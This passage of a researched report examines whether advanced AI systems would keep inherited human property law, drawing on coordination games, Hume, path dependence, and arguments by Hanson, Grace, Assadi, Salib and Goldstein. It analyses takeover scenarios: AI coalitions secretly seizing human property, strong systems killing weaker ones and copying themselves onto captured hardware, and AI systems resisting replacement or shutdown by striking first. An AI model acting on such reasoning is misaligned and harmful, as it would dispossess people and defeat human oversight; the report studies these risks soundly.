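# Would AI systems keep human law? Inherited law and property as a default coordination point

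## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI systems may one day do most kinds of work better than people, hold or manage much of the world's wealth, and deal largely with one another. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such systems would keep using the property law, contracts and courts that now settle who owns what among humans, and about whether humans would remain owners under them. In such an economy, people may have little labour to sell. They would live on their land, shares and savings, and so would depend on others continuing to honour their property rights.

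The claim starts from a world with many AI systems, from different developers and with different aims, none of which can overpower all the rest. They need common rules about ownership and about how disputes end. Otherwise each would devote a lot of resources to guarding and fighting. They all know human law because they learned from human text, and they already work in human markets, under human contracts and within reach of human courts. Each therefore expects the others to follow the inherited legal order, meaning the human law, property titles, contracts and courts in force when AI systems become powerful, and so does best to follow it too. Humans hold titles under that order, so they keep what they have. None of this requires the AI systems to like people or to think the law is just.

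The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about sharing a mutually acceptable law with future robots than about giving them the right values. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, came to agree with part of this, and added that law protects the weak best where no sharp boundary divides them from the strong. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would put it at risk by seizing human property. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argue that AI systems far more capable than humans could reach agreements with one another and leave humans out.

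Much of this dispute turns on a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Coordination games and focal points

Two drivers approach each other on a road without markings. Each can keep right or left, they cannot signal, and neither cares which side they use as long as they pass safely. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar McAdams (2000) assigns each driver a payoff of 0 for a safe pass and −20 for the risk of a head-on collision. In each cell below, the first number is Driver 1's payoff.

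| | Driver 2 keeps right | Driver 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | −20, −20 |
| Driver 1 keeps left | −20, −20 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, meaning that each party does best by choosing what the other chooses and that more than one shared choice would work. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Both drivers keeping right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left alone would go from 0 to −20. Both keeping left is another, for the same reason. In a third, each driver picks a side at random with even odds and gets −10 on average.

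The payoffs do not favour right over left, so each driver's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose Driver 1 puts the probability that Driver 2 keeps right at *p*. Driver 1 then loses an average of 20 × (1 − *p*) by keeping right and 20 × *p* by keeping left, so right is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. McAdams contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. Changing behaviour there requires changing the payoffs, typically by threatening punishment. In a coordination game, changing expectations is enough, which is why the claim about AI systems need not start by assuming an enforcer.

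These expectations need a basis, however. Driver 1 keeps right if Driver 2 will, Driver 2's choice depends on what Driver 2 expects of Driver 1, and so on without end. In *Convention*, the philosopher Lewis (1969) used the term common knowledge for the full series of such beliefs: everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. McAdams thinks people need only the lower-level expectations and some reason to believe that the higher ones exist, even if they never think them through.

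Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described how people get out of the regress in practice by looking for an option that stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangement. More than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. When he asked people to match a partner's call of a coin, 86 per cent said heads. In a later experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues, which McAdams recounts, 35.2 per cent of 88 people asked simply to name a flower said "rose". Among 90 others, who earned more if their answer matched an unknown partner's, the share was 66.7 per cent. Many in the second group had evidently thought of another flower first, then worked out what most people would say.

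Which option stands out depends on shared background. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Aaron Steelman, Schelling explained that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students at Yale. Men and women mostly attended separate colleges in New England, couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students, he said, almost never chose Grand Central. The claim about AI systems relies on shared training data in the same way. Systems that learned from one body of human writing have human statutes, judgments and contracts in common. Systems that came to learn mainly from one another's output might have something else in common.

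A message from outside can also create a focal point. In one experiment that McAdams cites, two players had three equally good ways to coordinate, and a suggestion from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40 to 98 per cent. In another, with four players, a non-binding signal from a randomly chosen player raised it from 17.8 to 78.9 per cent. McAdams argues that law works partly in this way. Many people hear of a law, and it usually comes from a single public source, so each person can use it to guess what the rest will do, even where nobody enforces it or regards it as a moral authority. He grants that such experiments did not test law itself and calls their support for his theory indirect.

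### Conventions and path dependence

When a population repeatedly faces the same coordination problem, its solution can become a convention, an equilibrium that persists because each party expects the others to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition, in which everyone conforms to a regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person prefers that everybody conform, provided that at most one person does not, and would have the same preference about some other, incompatible regularity if people followed that one instead. All of these facts are common knowledge. Conventions are arbitrary in Lewis's sense because another regularity would also have worked.

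An arbitrary arrangement can still be hard to change. Path dependence is the tendency of an arrangement to last because it came first and is hard to change. Suppose the drivers' game is changed so that two drivers who both keep left get 5 instead of 0, and let *p* now stand for the share of oncoming drivers who keep right. Keeping right yields −20 × (1 − *p*) on average, and keeping left yields 5 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*. Keeping right is better for a single driver whenever *p* is above 5/9. If nearly all traffic already keeps right, no driver gains by switching first, although all would gain by switching together.

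By this reasoning, inherited law has an advantage among AI systems that doesn't depend on its quality. Even if a better code existed and every system knew it was better, each might still draft its contracts under the old one because its trading partners do. But by the same calculation, parties who can switch together, and can trust one another to do so, lose nothing by switching.

### Property as a convention

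A deed to land is only a record. It has value because a buyer will pay the person it names, a bank will lend against it and a court will order an intruder out. Each does so because it expects the others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to. A bank can lose its money if it lends against a deed no court will uphold, and a buyer can lose the house by paying someone the land registry does not list. Everyone who deals in property therefore does best to recognise the owner whom the rest recognise. An AI system that accepted land or shares in payment would be in the same position, and a human's title would keep its value among AI systems as long as enough of them expected the others to honour it.

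The idea is old. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume imagined people who have agreed that possessions should be stable and must now decide who gets what. He thought it would be pleasant to give each thing to the person best suited to use it, but that people would quarrel endlessly over who that was. The solution that would occur to them at once is for everyone to keep what he already has. On this view, property is "nothing but a stable possession" that rests on convention. Hume added that the rule appeals to people because they grow fond of what they have long enjoyed. That reason may not apply to AI systems, but the worry about endless quarrels applies well because it does not depend on human feeling.

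Game theorists have since modeled Hume's rule numerically. McAdams uses an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which two equally strong people find some firewood. Each can fight for it or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter takes the wood, worth 2. If both give way, they share it. If both fight, each can expect to lose more than they gain.

| | Newcomer gives way | Newcomer fights |
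|---|---|---|
| Holder gives way | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Holder fights | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the rule is that whoever already holds the wood will fight for it and the newcomer will give way. The holder gets 2 and would get 1 by giving way. The newcomer gets 0 and would get −2 by fighting. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule is an equilibrium and can last without police. The opposite rule, under which holders give way to newcomers, is also an equilibrium. People nearly everywhere favour the holder because of what stands out to them, not because of the payoffs.

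Two features of this game weaken the comparison with traffic. First, as Sugden himself pointed out, property is not a coordination problem of Lewis's kind. A driver who keeps right wants everyone else to keep right, but an owner who stands firm would be happier if everyone else always gave way. Each possible assignment of property has winners and losers, so somebody always has a motive to look for another. Second, the newcomer has reason to respect possession only if fighting would be worse for them than giving way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints a version of the game in which two fighters get one half each, and describes the holder's rule as an equilibrium there too. It is not an equilibrium with those numbers, because the newcomer gets one half by fighting and nothing by giving way. Fighting is often worse than giving way between equals, but it may not be for an AI system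 far stronger than the human owner. The human's title would then depend on what third parties do.

Some experimental evidence from human subjects supports the idea that a legal rule can change conduct in such disputes by helping the parties coordinate. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler held sanctions and the legitimacy of the law constant and varied the situation. A mandatory rule in a property dispute affected compliance only where the parties had something to coordinate on. This implies that the mere existence of a rule will not change the behavior of a party that has no need to coordinate.

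### Three questions inside the claim

The claim joins three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

AI systems might not settle on any common order. The games above assume at least two parties that would each lose from a clash, but a single system able to overpower everyone else would have nobody it needed to coordinate with. Rival blocs of AI systems might also each keep their own rules, just as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. These blocs might fight or bargain where they met.

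The common order may not be the inherited one. Human law is written down, widely known and already in use, but the world has many legal systems. McAdams notes that when several governments endorse different standards, one other voice endorsing a single standard may be the one that stands out. For dealings across borders, AI systems might therefore find it easier to converge on a new uniform code. This is less of a problem for land, since a given plot normally lies under one state's law.

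One party can also hold title to a thing while another controls it. Hume counted a person as possessing a thing when he could use, move or destroy it. By that test an AI system that ran a factory would possess it, even if the deed named a human owner. Hume thought that assigning goods to the present possessor was useful only when a society first formed, and that other grounds, such as first occupation, long possession and inheritance, had to replace it afterwards. His account would favour the human's title if AI systems saw themselves as continuing an existing society, and whoever was running the factory if they saw themselves as founding a new one. He also told of two Greek colonies that each sent a runner to claim an abandoned city. The slower man threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived, and Hume found no way to decide which colony owned the city.

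Another weakness of inherited titles is that they owe much to luck. Hume, in *Of the transference of property by consent*, conceded that the rules of property "depend very much on chance" and often leave people and goods badly matched. His remedy was to let owners trade. Other parties might prefer to start again, and the mechanism that sustains an old law can also establish a new one. *Expressive Law* hypothesises that announcing a law can change expectations and so move behaviour from one equilibrium to another. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point.

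AI systems could keep human law without keeping humans' place in it, because rules about how property works are separable from rules about who may own it. They could keep deeds, contracts and courts for their dealings with one another and stop honouring the deeds that humans hold. They would then share a legal order that was almost wholly inherited, and humans would have lost everything. Humans could also keep every formal right and still grow poor through taxes or new statutes passed in the ordinary way. Or AI systems might write an entirely new code and reserve a generous share for people. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that AI systems would find common rules, because their dispute with Hanson, Grace and Assadi is over whether those rules would still protect humans.

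## Arguments that AI systems would keep the inherited law

Anyone who expects AI systems to leave human property alone has to explain both why the systems would hold one another to a common law and why that law would still cover people who may have become useless to them. In 2009, Hanson took the first for granted and mainly addressed the second.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots keep the law than about whether they are weak or have the right values. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak ones that would stay low in status. At a workshop soon afterwards, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson compared the choice to that of people forced to leave their country. They would look for a place that paid for their skills, sold good things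 cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would not look for one whose inhabitants were short, stupid and sickly, or choose by reading surveys of its values. While robots have roughly human abilities, he thought, people should want them to be capable partners who keep the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need their neighbours to respect their property.

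For this to work, robots must need a law among themselves, they must apply the same law to people, and people must own enough to live on. Hanson stated the second condition outright, but he did not explain why robots would not keep one law for each other and another for humans. He later gave part of a reason in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016), where he counted shared laws, languages and places of settlement among the longest-lasting things people have, because everyone relies on them at once and they are hard to change. He also described a world run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems do almost all the work in a few crowded cities, while ordinary humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live on their investments in the em economy. Hanson wrote that ems could easily buy the humans out but would not care enough to do so as long as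 they had energy, raw materials and cooling. He thought it reasonable to hope that ems would leave humans in peace, just as people now rarely kill retirees for their savings.

Ems are an easier case than AI systems, however, because they start out with human minds and fit into human jobs and institutions. Hanson expected a more jarring change if ordinary robots replaced people directly, with existing arrangements more likely to disappear wholesale. Even his ems belong to clans that may negotiate which legal rules apply to their disputes, so they might not use among themselves the law they use with humans. He thought the main long-run danger to humans was war or revolution among the ems, and he expected retired ems, who would run slowly and live on savings, to side with humans in favouring stability.

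Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, has compared humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support old people, most of whom they have never met, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. Patel thinks AI systems might support humans for the same reason, provided the burden stayed moderate. Taxpayers would try to escape a 99 per cent tax rate or a ban on working. But the comparison leaves out some of what protects real pensioners. Workers expect to draw a pension themselves and have parents who already do, and retired people vote in large numbers. No AI system will become an elderly human. A stronger argument would give AI systems a reason to protect human owners that does not depend on resembling humans.

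### A commitment to side with whoever is attacked

Grace at first thought that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but came to think that the calculation that seems to support this view describes one powerful AI system facing one person, and does not carry over to a world with many of each. In the calculation, a strong agent gains by taking someone's property when the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the owner would produce with it. Cheap AI labour could make this true of most humans soon after it overtook them.

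Where there is no law and no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and everyone suffers from the fighting. On Grace's account, law ends this because a very large group commits in advance to defend whoever is attacked, so a strong agent that turns on a weak one faces the whole group. Grace uses "law" only for this arrangement. If politicians passed a statute that let people steal from one ethnic minority, she would count the statute as a breach of law, because its supporters would have left the group that defends everyone. Humans could therefore be safe without any strength, as long as most of the power in the world stayed committed to defending everyone, whoever held it.

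Leaving the group is hard because an agent that wants to rob a minority has to win over a majority, weighted by power, before the rest find out. Everyone it approaches can report the plan and risks punishment for keeping quiet. A larger conspiracy is also easier to notice and alarms the rest more. If, for illustration, each agent approached has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the plotters have about a 37 per cent chance of staying undetected after approaching 100 agents, and less than a 1 per cent chance after approaching 500.

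The protection therefore depends on how many separate decisions make up a majority. A million copies of one AI model might all give the same answer, in which case the plotters need to persuade only a few model families. A model family is one developer's line of models, whose copies tend to choose alike. With five families and the same 1 per cent chance that each reveals the plot, it stays secret 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, Grace argued that three agents who together held as much power as everyone else would find a takeover much easier to organise than millions would. She thought a wide gap between strong and weak was not harmful in itself if the strong were numerous, though she worried about a clear boundary between humans and AI systems.

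Grace also asked whether the arrangement depends on human feeling. Compassion would probably stop most people from robbing the powerless even if they could do it safely, so the safety of elderly or left-handed people is weak evidence about the effect of law. She looked instead at people whom many others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and some foreigners. They do lose property, sometimes under a pretence of justice, but she thought they usually fared much better than they would without law. She admitted that she had not looked into it extensively. Assadi takes his evidence from hunter-gatherers, who commonly expect a successful hunter to share his kill and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Humans lived this way for most of their history, so he concludes that secure property comes from its usefulness in large economies, not from instinct. If he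 is right, AI systems could respect property without a human instinct for it. His argument does not settle how much of the protection of the weak comes from sympathy, which was Grace's question.

### The fear of being next

Grace noticed another deterrent, which would work even on conspirators who were sure to succeed. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects the next attempt to find support, which makes it easier to organise. The winners then belong to a smaller group that has already robbed its weakest members. Assadi based his case on this precedent effect, the loss an owner expects to suffer itself once somebody has taken others' property.

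Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans but mostly because other owners would then fear for their own property, and people would work and invest less. He cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce. Alaska is an easy case, though, because a trillion dollars divided among some 340 million other Americans is about $3,000 each, and a mild worry about losing one's own house would outweigh that.

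Alaskans also work, trade and resemble other Americans. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan pressed Assadi on a world in which humans do nothing useful. AI systems could then take property only from those who no longer produced anything, which would give a working AI system no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi answered with three grades of AI system, from weakest to strongest. The weakest know that better models will one day replace them. They will then have savings and no work, which is the position humans are already in. If they help set a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful, they will be next to lose theirs. He thought this argument could hold even after basic science was finished, because changing fashions and forms of business would still make some systems obsolete. He also asked why, if engineers could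 keep upgrading old AI systems so that none became obsolete, they couldn't do the same for humans. Filan replied that developers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain for it.

This argument applies to systems that expect to become weaker than others, but not to those that expect to remain the strongest. Filan supposed that the best possible AI systems did 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones did 40 per cent and humans did none. Assadi thought that if the strong systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, and the robbery would no longer be worthwhile. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi said that the weaker systems could wreck their own hardware first, since computers are easier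 to ruin than land. He added that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the strong systems would have to rebuild what they had destroyed. The two agreed that it is an open empirical question how easy it will be to destroy valuable computers in future.

The same fear might also speed up a collapse. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying some expropriation, and that once one had done so the others would have less reason to refrain. If 200 systems each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one tried would be about 63 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AI systems would police one another, which again relies on Grace's standing majority.

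Human treatment of animals is a rough test of whether concern about setting a bad precedent restrains behaviour. People kill pigs, although anyone who expects AI to surpass humans has the same reason as Assadi's A systems to avoid setting a bad example. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about future AI, that pigs do not respect a rule against killing, and that people have a special use for pigs as food. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. If that is right, it suggests that a possible future penalty for a bad precedent is a weak motive when the link between the two is speculative. Assadi put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

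### How strong the fear must be

How much fear it takes to deter AI systems from seizing human property depends on how much they would gain. The following illustration is this report's own. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and a large number of AI systems split the rest evenly. If the AI systems take the human share and divide it evenly, each one's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*), a rise of *h*/(1 − *h*).

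| Human share of all wealth | Rise in each AI system's holdings |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

An AI system that cares only about its expected wealth will hold back from seizing human property only if it expects to lose more from the precedent than it gains from the seizure. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of total wealth, and the seizure creates a chance *q* that others will later take everything the system has, including its part of the proceeds. The system can then expect to end up with (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original holdings, which is a loss only if *q* is greater than *h*. If humans hold 5 per cent, a chance above 5 per cent is enough to deter the system. If they hold half, it would have to think it more likely than not that it would lose everything. Likewise, if the seizure shrank total wealth by a fraction smaller than *h*,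 the AI systems would still gain.

The precedent effect therefore protects small human holdings much better than large ones. Even 5 per cent of a vast economy could keep every human comfortable. A cautious system would hold back at an even lower chance of losing everything, because that loss would hurt it far more than a 5 per cent gain would help. But taking a small share from owners who can't resist may cause little alarm, so *q* may be low when *h* is low. The gain also depends on how the property is split. If AI systems with 60 per cent of all AI wealth took the human 5 per cent and shared it only among themselves, each would gain 8.8 per cent, and the systems left out would have the most to fear.

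Large human holdings are a harder problem because humans own nearly everything today. This may not matter while AI systems are too weak to take that property, or still need people to run power stations and factories. The danger would come if AI systems became able to take it while humans still owned a large part of the world. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property lawfully, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. On these figures, his argument gets stronger the further that process has gone before a seizure becomes possible. If AI capability jumped suddenly, AI systems would have the least reason to hold back, because humans would still own so much.

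### Change without a clean break

Several writers expect that AI systems would never stand outside human institutions and decide whether to keep them. Patel imagines thousands of firms that gradually mix human and AI workers and grow quickly. Humans start with the computers, capital and physical labour that early AI systems will lack. An AI system could try to build its own economy in a desert, but it would lose out to those that leased car factories and signed power contracts. Patel adds that legal systems have adapted before. Lawmakers in 1780 did not foresee multinational companies with millions of workers in their supply chains, yet the American government still governs Apple. He cautions that if rules on AI are too burdensome, the growth may move to a country with few rules, which could then set the terms.

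Assadi gives a reason why the mixing should last. Test scores that go together in people diverge in AI systems, which can win programming contests and still struggle to book a flight. He therefore does not expect AI to go in a single day from being too weak to take part in the economy to being too strong to need it. AI systems would spend years earning, saving and signing contracts under human law, and by the time human labour was worthless they would be "stuck with" a property system descended from that law. This is path dependence, as in the drivers' game. It explains well why AI systems would keep some version of contracts and titles, but less well why they would keep honouring the titles of people who no longer traded with them.

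The essayist Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion by another route. He was replying to Simon Lermen, who thought it silly to argue about how many galaxies today's shareholders will own. Alexander agreed that property rights would not obviously survive, but defended their survival as one scenario among many. In that scenario, AI systems follow their specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, and specifications keep telling them to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. The companies and policymakers in charge are rich and have an interest in keeping the existing order. Most importantly, nobody has time to change it, and revolutions are as hard to stage during the arrival of advanced AI as at any other time.

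Alexander's argument assumes that AI systems do what their developers intend. If they don't, he wrote, nobody gets anything. His argument therefore cannot support Assadi, who wants property to restrain systems with aims of their own. The point about time also depends on whether time is measured for humans or for AI systems. Hanson's ems run about a thousand times faster than humans and could fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years. A transition too quick for human politicians to replace the law might give AI systems at that speed centuries to write and adopt a new code.

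### Gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that peace between humans and AI systems can rest on trade. They consider moderately powerful AI systems, roughly at human level, whose goals differ from people's. Under present law, a developer owns its AI system and may switch it off or reprogram it. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so the system has reason to resist replacement. Each side does best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing.

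They argue that a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in and nobody left to sue. Ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, are small enough to enforce. Without a contract, a buyer who has received the goods does better by refusing to pay. A contract lets the seller sue and the court make the buyer pay, and the costs of the case leave both worse off than if they had kept the bargain. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every completed exchange.

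An attack ends the game, but exchanges can go on. After 1,667 rounds, a side that has traded peacefully has earned just over 5,000, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein reduce the combined game to this:

| | AI system attacks | AI system trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

They write that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. With these payoffs it is not dominant, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. The rights turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it put the chance of an attack below one half, and if trade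 were worth 10,000, below about 83 per cent. Contracts make peace possible and raise its value, but each side still has to think peace is likely enough.

The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and say that including it would only require more rounds. With a constant discount rate, this is true only if the rate is low enough. If the rate is above about 0.06 per cent per round, a gain of 3 in every round forever is worth less than 5,000 today. Parties that trade every day could discount the future by about a fifth each year and still prefer peace, but parties that trade once a year could hardly discount it at all. Salib and Goldstein also note that the model needs a game with no fixed last round.

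They cite evidence from trade among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial fits Assadi's account at least as well as theirs, because the participants received a financial stake, not a trading partner. Both findings are about people who already shared a great deal, and neither is evidence about what happens when one side has nothing left to sell.

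Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if humans have nothing to offer, private rights for AI systems "will generate no human safety", and an AI system would again do best by seizing what humans have. Trade in land and materials would delay this only until those had changed hands. They think human labour could keep its value for a long time because of comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up to do a job. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only $300, so she hires him. Similarly, an AI system that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay humans to look after its server racks. But an AI system, unlike the lawyer, can copy itself to get more working hours, and Salib and Goldstein concede that this makes the human advantage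 uncertain.

Assadi names two differences between his argument and Salib and Goldstein's. His humans can live on property income without working. He also thinks that property rights would push companies to make AI systems that share human goals, whereas Salib and Goldstein take those goals as given. Trade protects humans best early on, when AI systems need their work and equipment, while the precedent effect protects them best once their share of wealth has shrunk. Humans would therefore be most at risk if their labour lost its value while they still owned half the world's wealth.

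### Something to lose

Both accounts require AI systems to own property before they become powerful. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of further punishment can't deter a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. They think a right not to be switched off would not be enough on its own, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew stronger, and because it would make AI systems better off only at humans' expense. They instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injury, as corporations can. The illustration above leads to the same conclusion, because if AI systems own nothing, the human share is 100 per cent and there are no AI holdings for a bad precedent to threaten.

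Assadi would extend such rights only to systems with fairly consistent goals across many situations, not to the models available at the start of 2026. Those systems could refuse work, earn wages and own land, shares or bonds. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it runs on. It argues that AI systems would stay loyal to such a settlement partly because they would want protection from one another. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) more modestly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems a reason to cooperate.

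One objection to giving AI systems rights is that it might become illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance human rights against one another under due process and could weigh AI systems' rights in the same way. It accepts that switching off a system without rights takes less paperwork, but warns that such a system may be less willing to cooperate.

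The other objection is that a developer that spends heavily on training a system has little reason to build one that can keep its wages. Filan has wondered whether the proposal amounts to a pause on AI development. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also covers whether companies could profit from such systems. Assadi answers that developers would train systems to hand over most of their pay willingly, or would keep a share of each system's earnings. Filan objected that a company able to make an AI system give away its wages could make it do anything else the company wanted, and would not need property law for safety. Assadi replied that the first systems may well be that obedient, but that values would drift as developers and AI systems produced later generations, and people would want their property titles to be secure before that happened.

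## Models of when a convention lasts and when it is replaced

The case that AI systems would keep human law relies largely on path dependence. Economists have studied when path dependence makes arrangements last, mostly using machines and technical standards as examples. They disagree about whether people who can bargain with one another ever keep an inefficient arrangement for long.

### Increasing returns

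*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the buyers initially prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose a buyer's favourite is initially worth 5 points more to them than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by 1 at random with each choice. Once either technology leads by 6, even buyers who prefer the other choose the leader, so the lead only grows. With these numbers that happens after 36 choices on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

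Arthur called this outcome lock-in. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could not predict the winner, and the winner may not be the better technology. After lock-in, a small subsidy to the loser changes nothing, but a large one can drive out the winner. Arthur's examples include the 1433 Uccello clock in Florence cathedral, whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he added that buyers who look ahead can make lock-in more likely, because they choose what they expect later buyers to choose.

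The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival layouts were on sale, including one whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Touch typing arrived late in that decade and was designed for Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers then bought machines that typists could use, and typists learned the layout that employers owned. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of other designs began to offer QWERTY too.

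David traced the lock-in to three causes. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

David later applied similar reasoning to law. In a system built on precedent, such as English common law, a new ruling has to fit the earlier ones, or people can't predict how courts will decide and the law becomes harder to teach. Each ruling therefore narrows the choice of later ones. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, accepted that whole institutions sometimes collapse and are replaced, but thought that people usually find it easier to modify the ones they have.

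Some of these pressures would affect AI systems less than they affect people. A typist needs weeks to learn a new layout, whereas Assadi notes that Gemini 3, a Google model, can summarise a 50,000-word book in 10 seconds. Learning a new legal code would take such a system very little time. But it would still have to deal with registries, contracts and courts that refer to one another, and guess which code its trading partners were using.

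### Whether parties who can bargain stay locked in

If everyone would gain by leaving a bad standard, somebody can profit by organising the move. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based their objection to Arthur and David on this. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accepted that early choices often last. Some do no harm, and others look like mistakes only because of things nobody knew at the time. But they doubted that people would stay with a choice they knew to be worse when they had an affordable way out.

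Liebowitz and Margolis used an example of Arthur's in which the first person to adopt A gets 10 and the first to adopt B gets 4, but B is worth more once enough people have joined. Early adopters choose A and lock everyone in. Liebowitz and Margolis then treated A and B as places where firms might settle. Someone who owns the land at B can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the money from later arrivals. If 100 firms are expected, the owner at B can spend up to 2,090 on such offers and the owner at A only 1,450, so B wins. A patent can let its owner do the same for a technology.

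The two economists also disputed the history. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. They pointed out that Sony's Beta video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977 because VHS tapes ran longer. A two-year lead in one product is a much smaller advantage than human law has, but the case shows that users will leave a leading product for a rival with a feature they clearly want.

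Applied to AI systems, the objection is that they would not keep human law merely because it came first, and would switch if they knew of a legal order that suited them better and could pay one another to adopt it. One difficulty is that nobody owns a legal order, so nobody can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money by charging later ones. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves claimed only that there was no evidence of harmful lock-in in private markets, and wrote that less is known outside them. But a group planning to seize human property would not need to own the new order, because it could promise early members a larger share of what it took.

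### How much power has to move together

A simple example shows how many systems would have to switch. Suppose AI systems hold nearly all the world's power (its money, machines and weapons), and let *p* be the share held by systems that use the inherited order. A contract is useful only with partners who honour it, so suppose that using the inherited order is worth *p* to each system and using a rival order is worth 1.5 × (1 − *p*). Each system would get 1.5 if everyone used the rival, compared with 1 if everyone used the inherited order.

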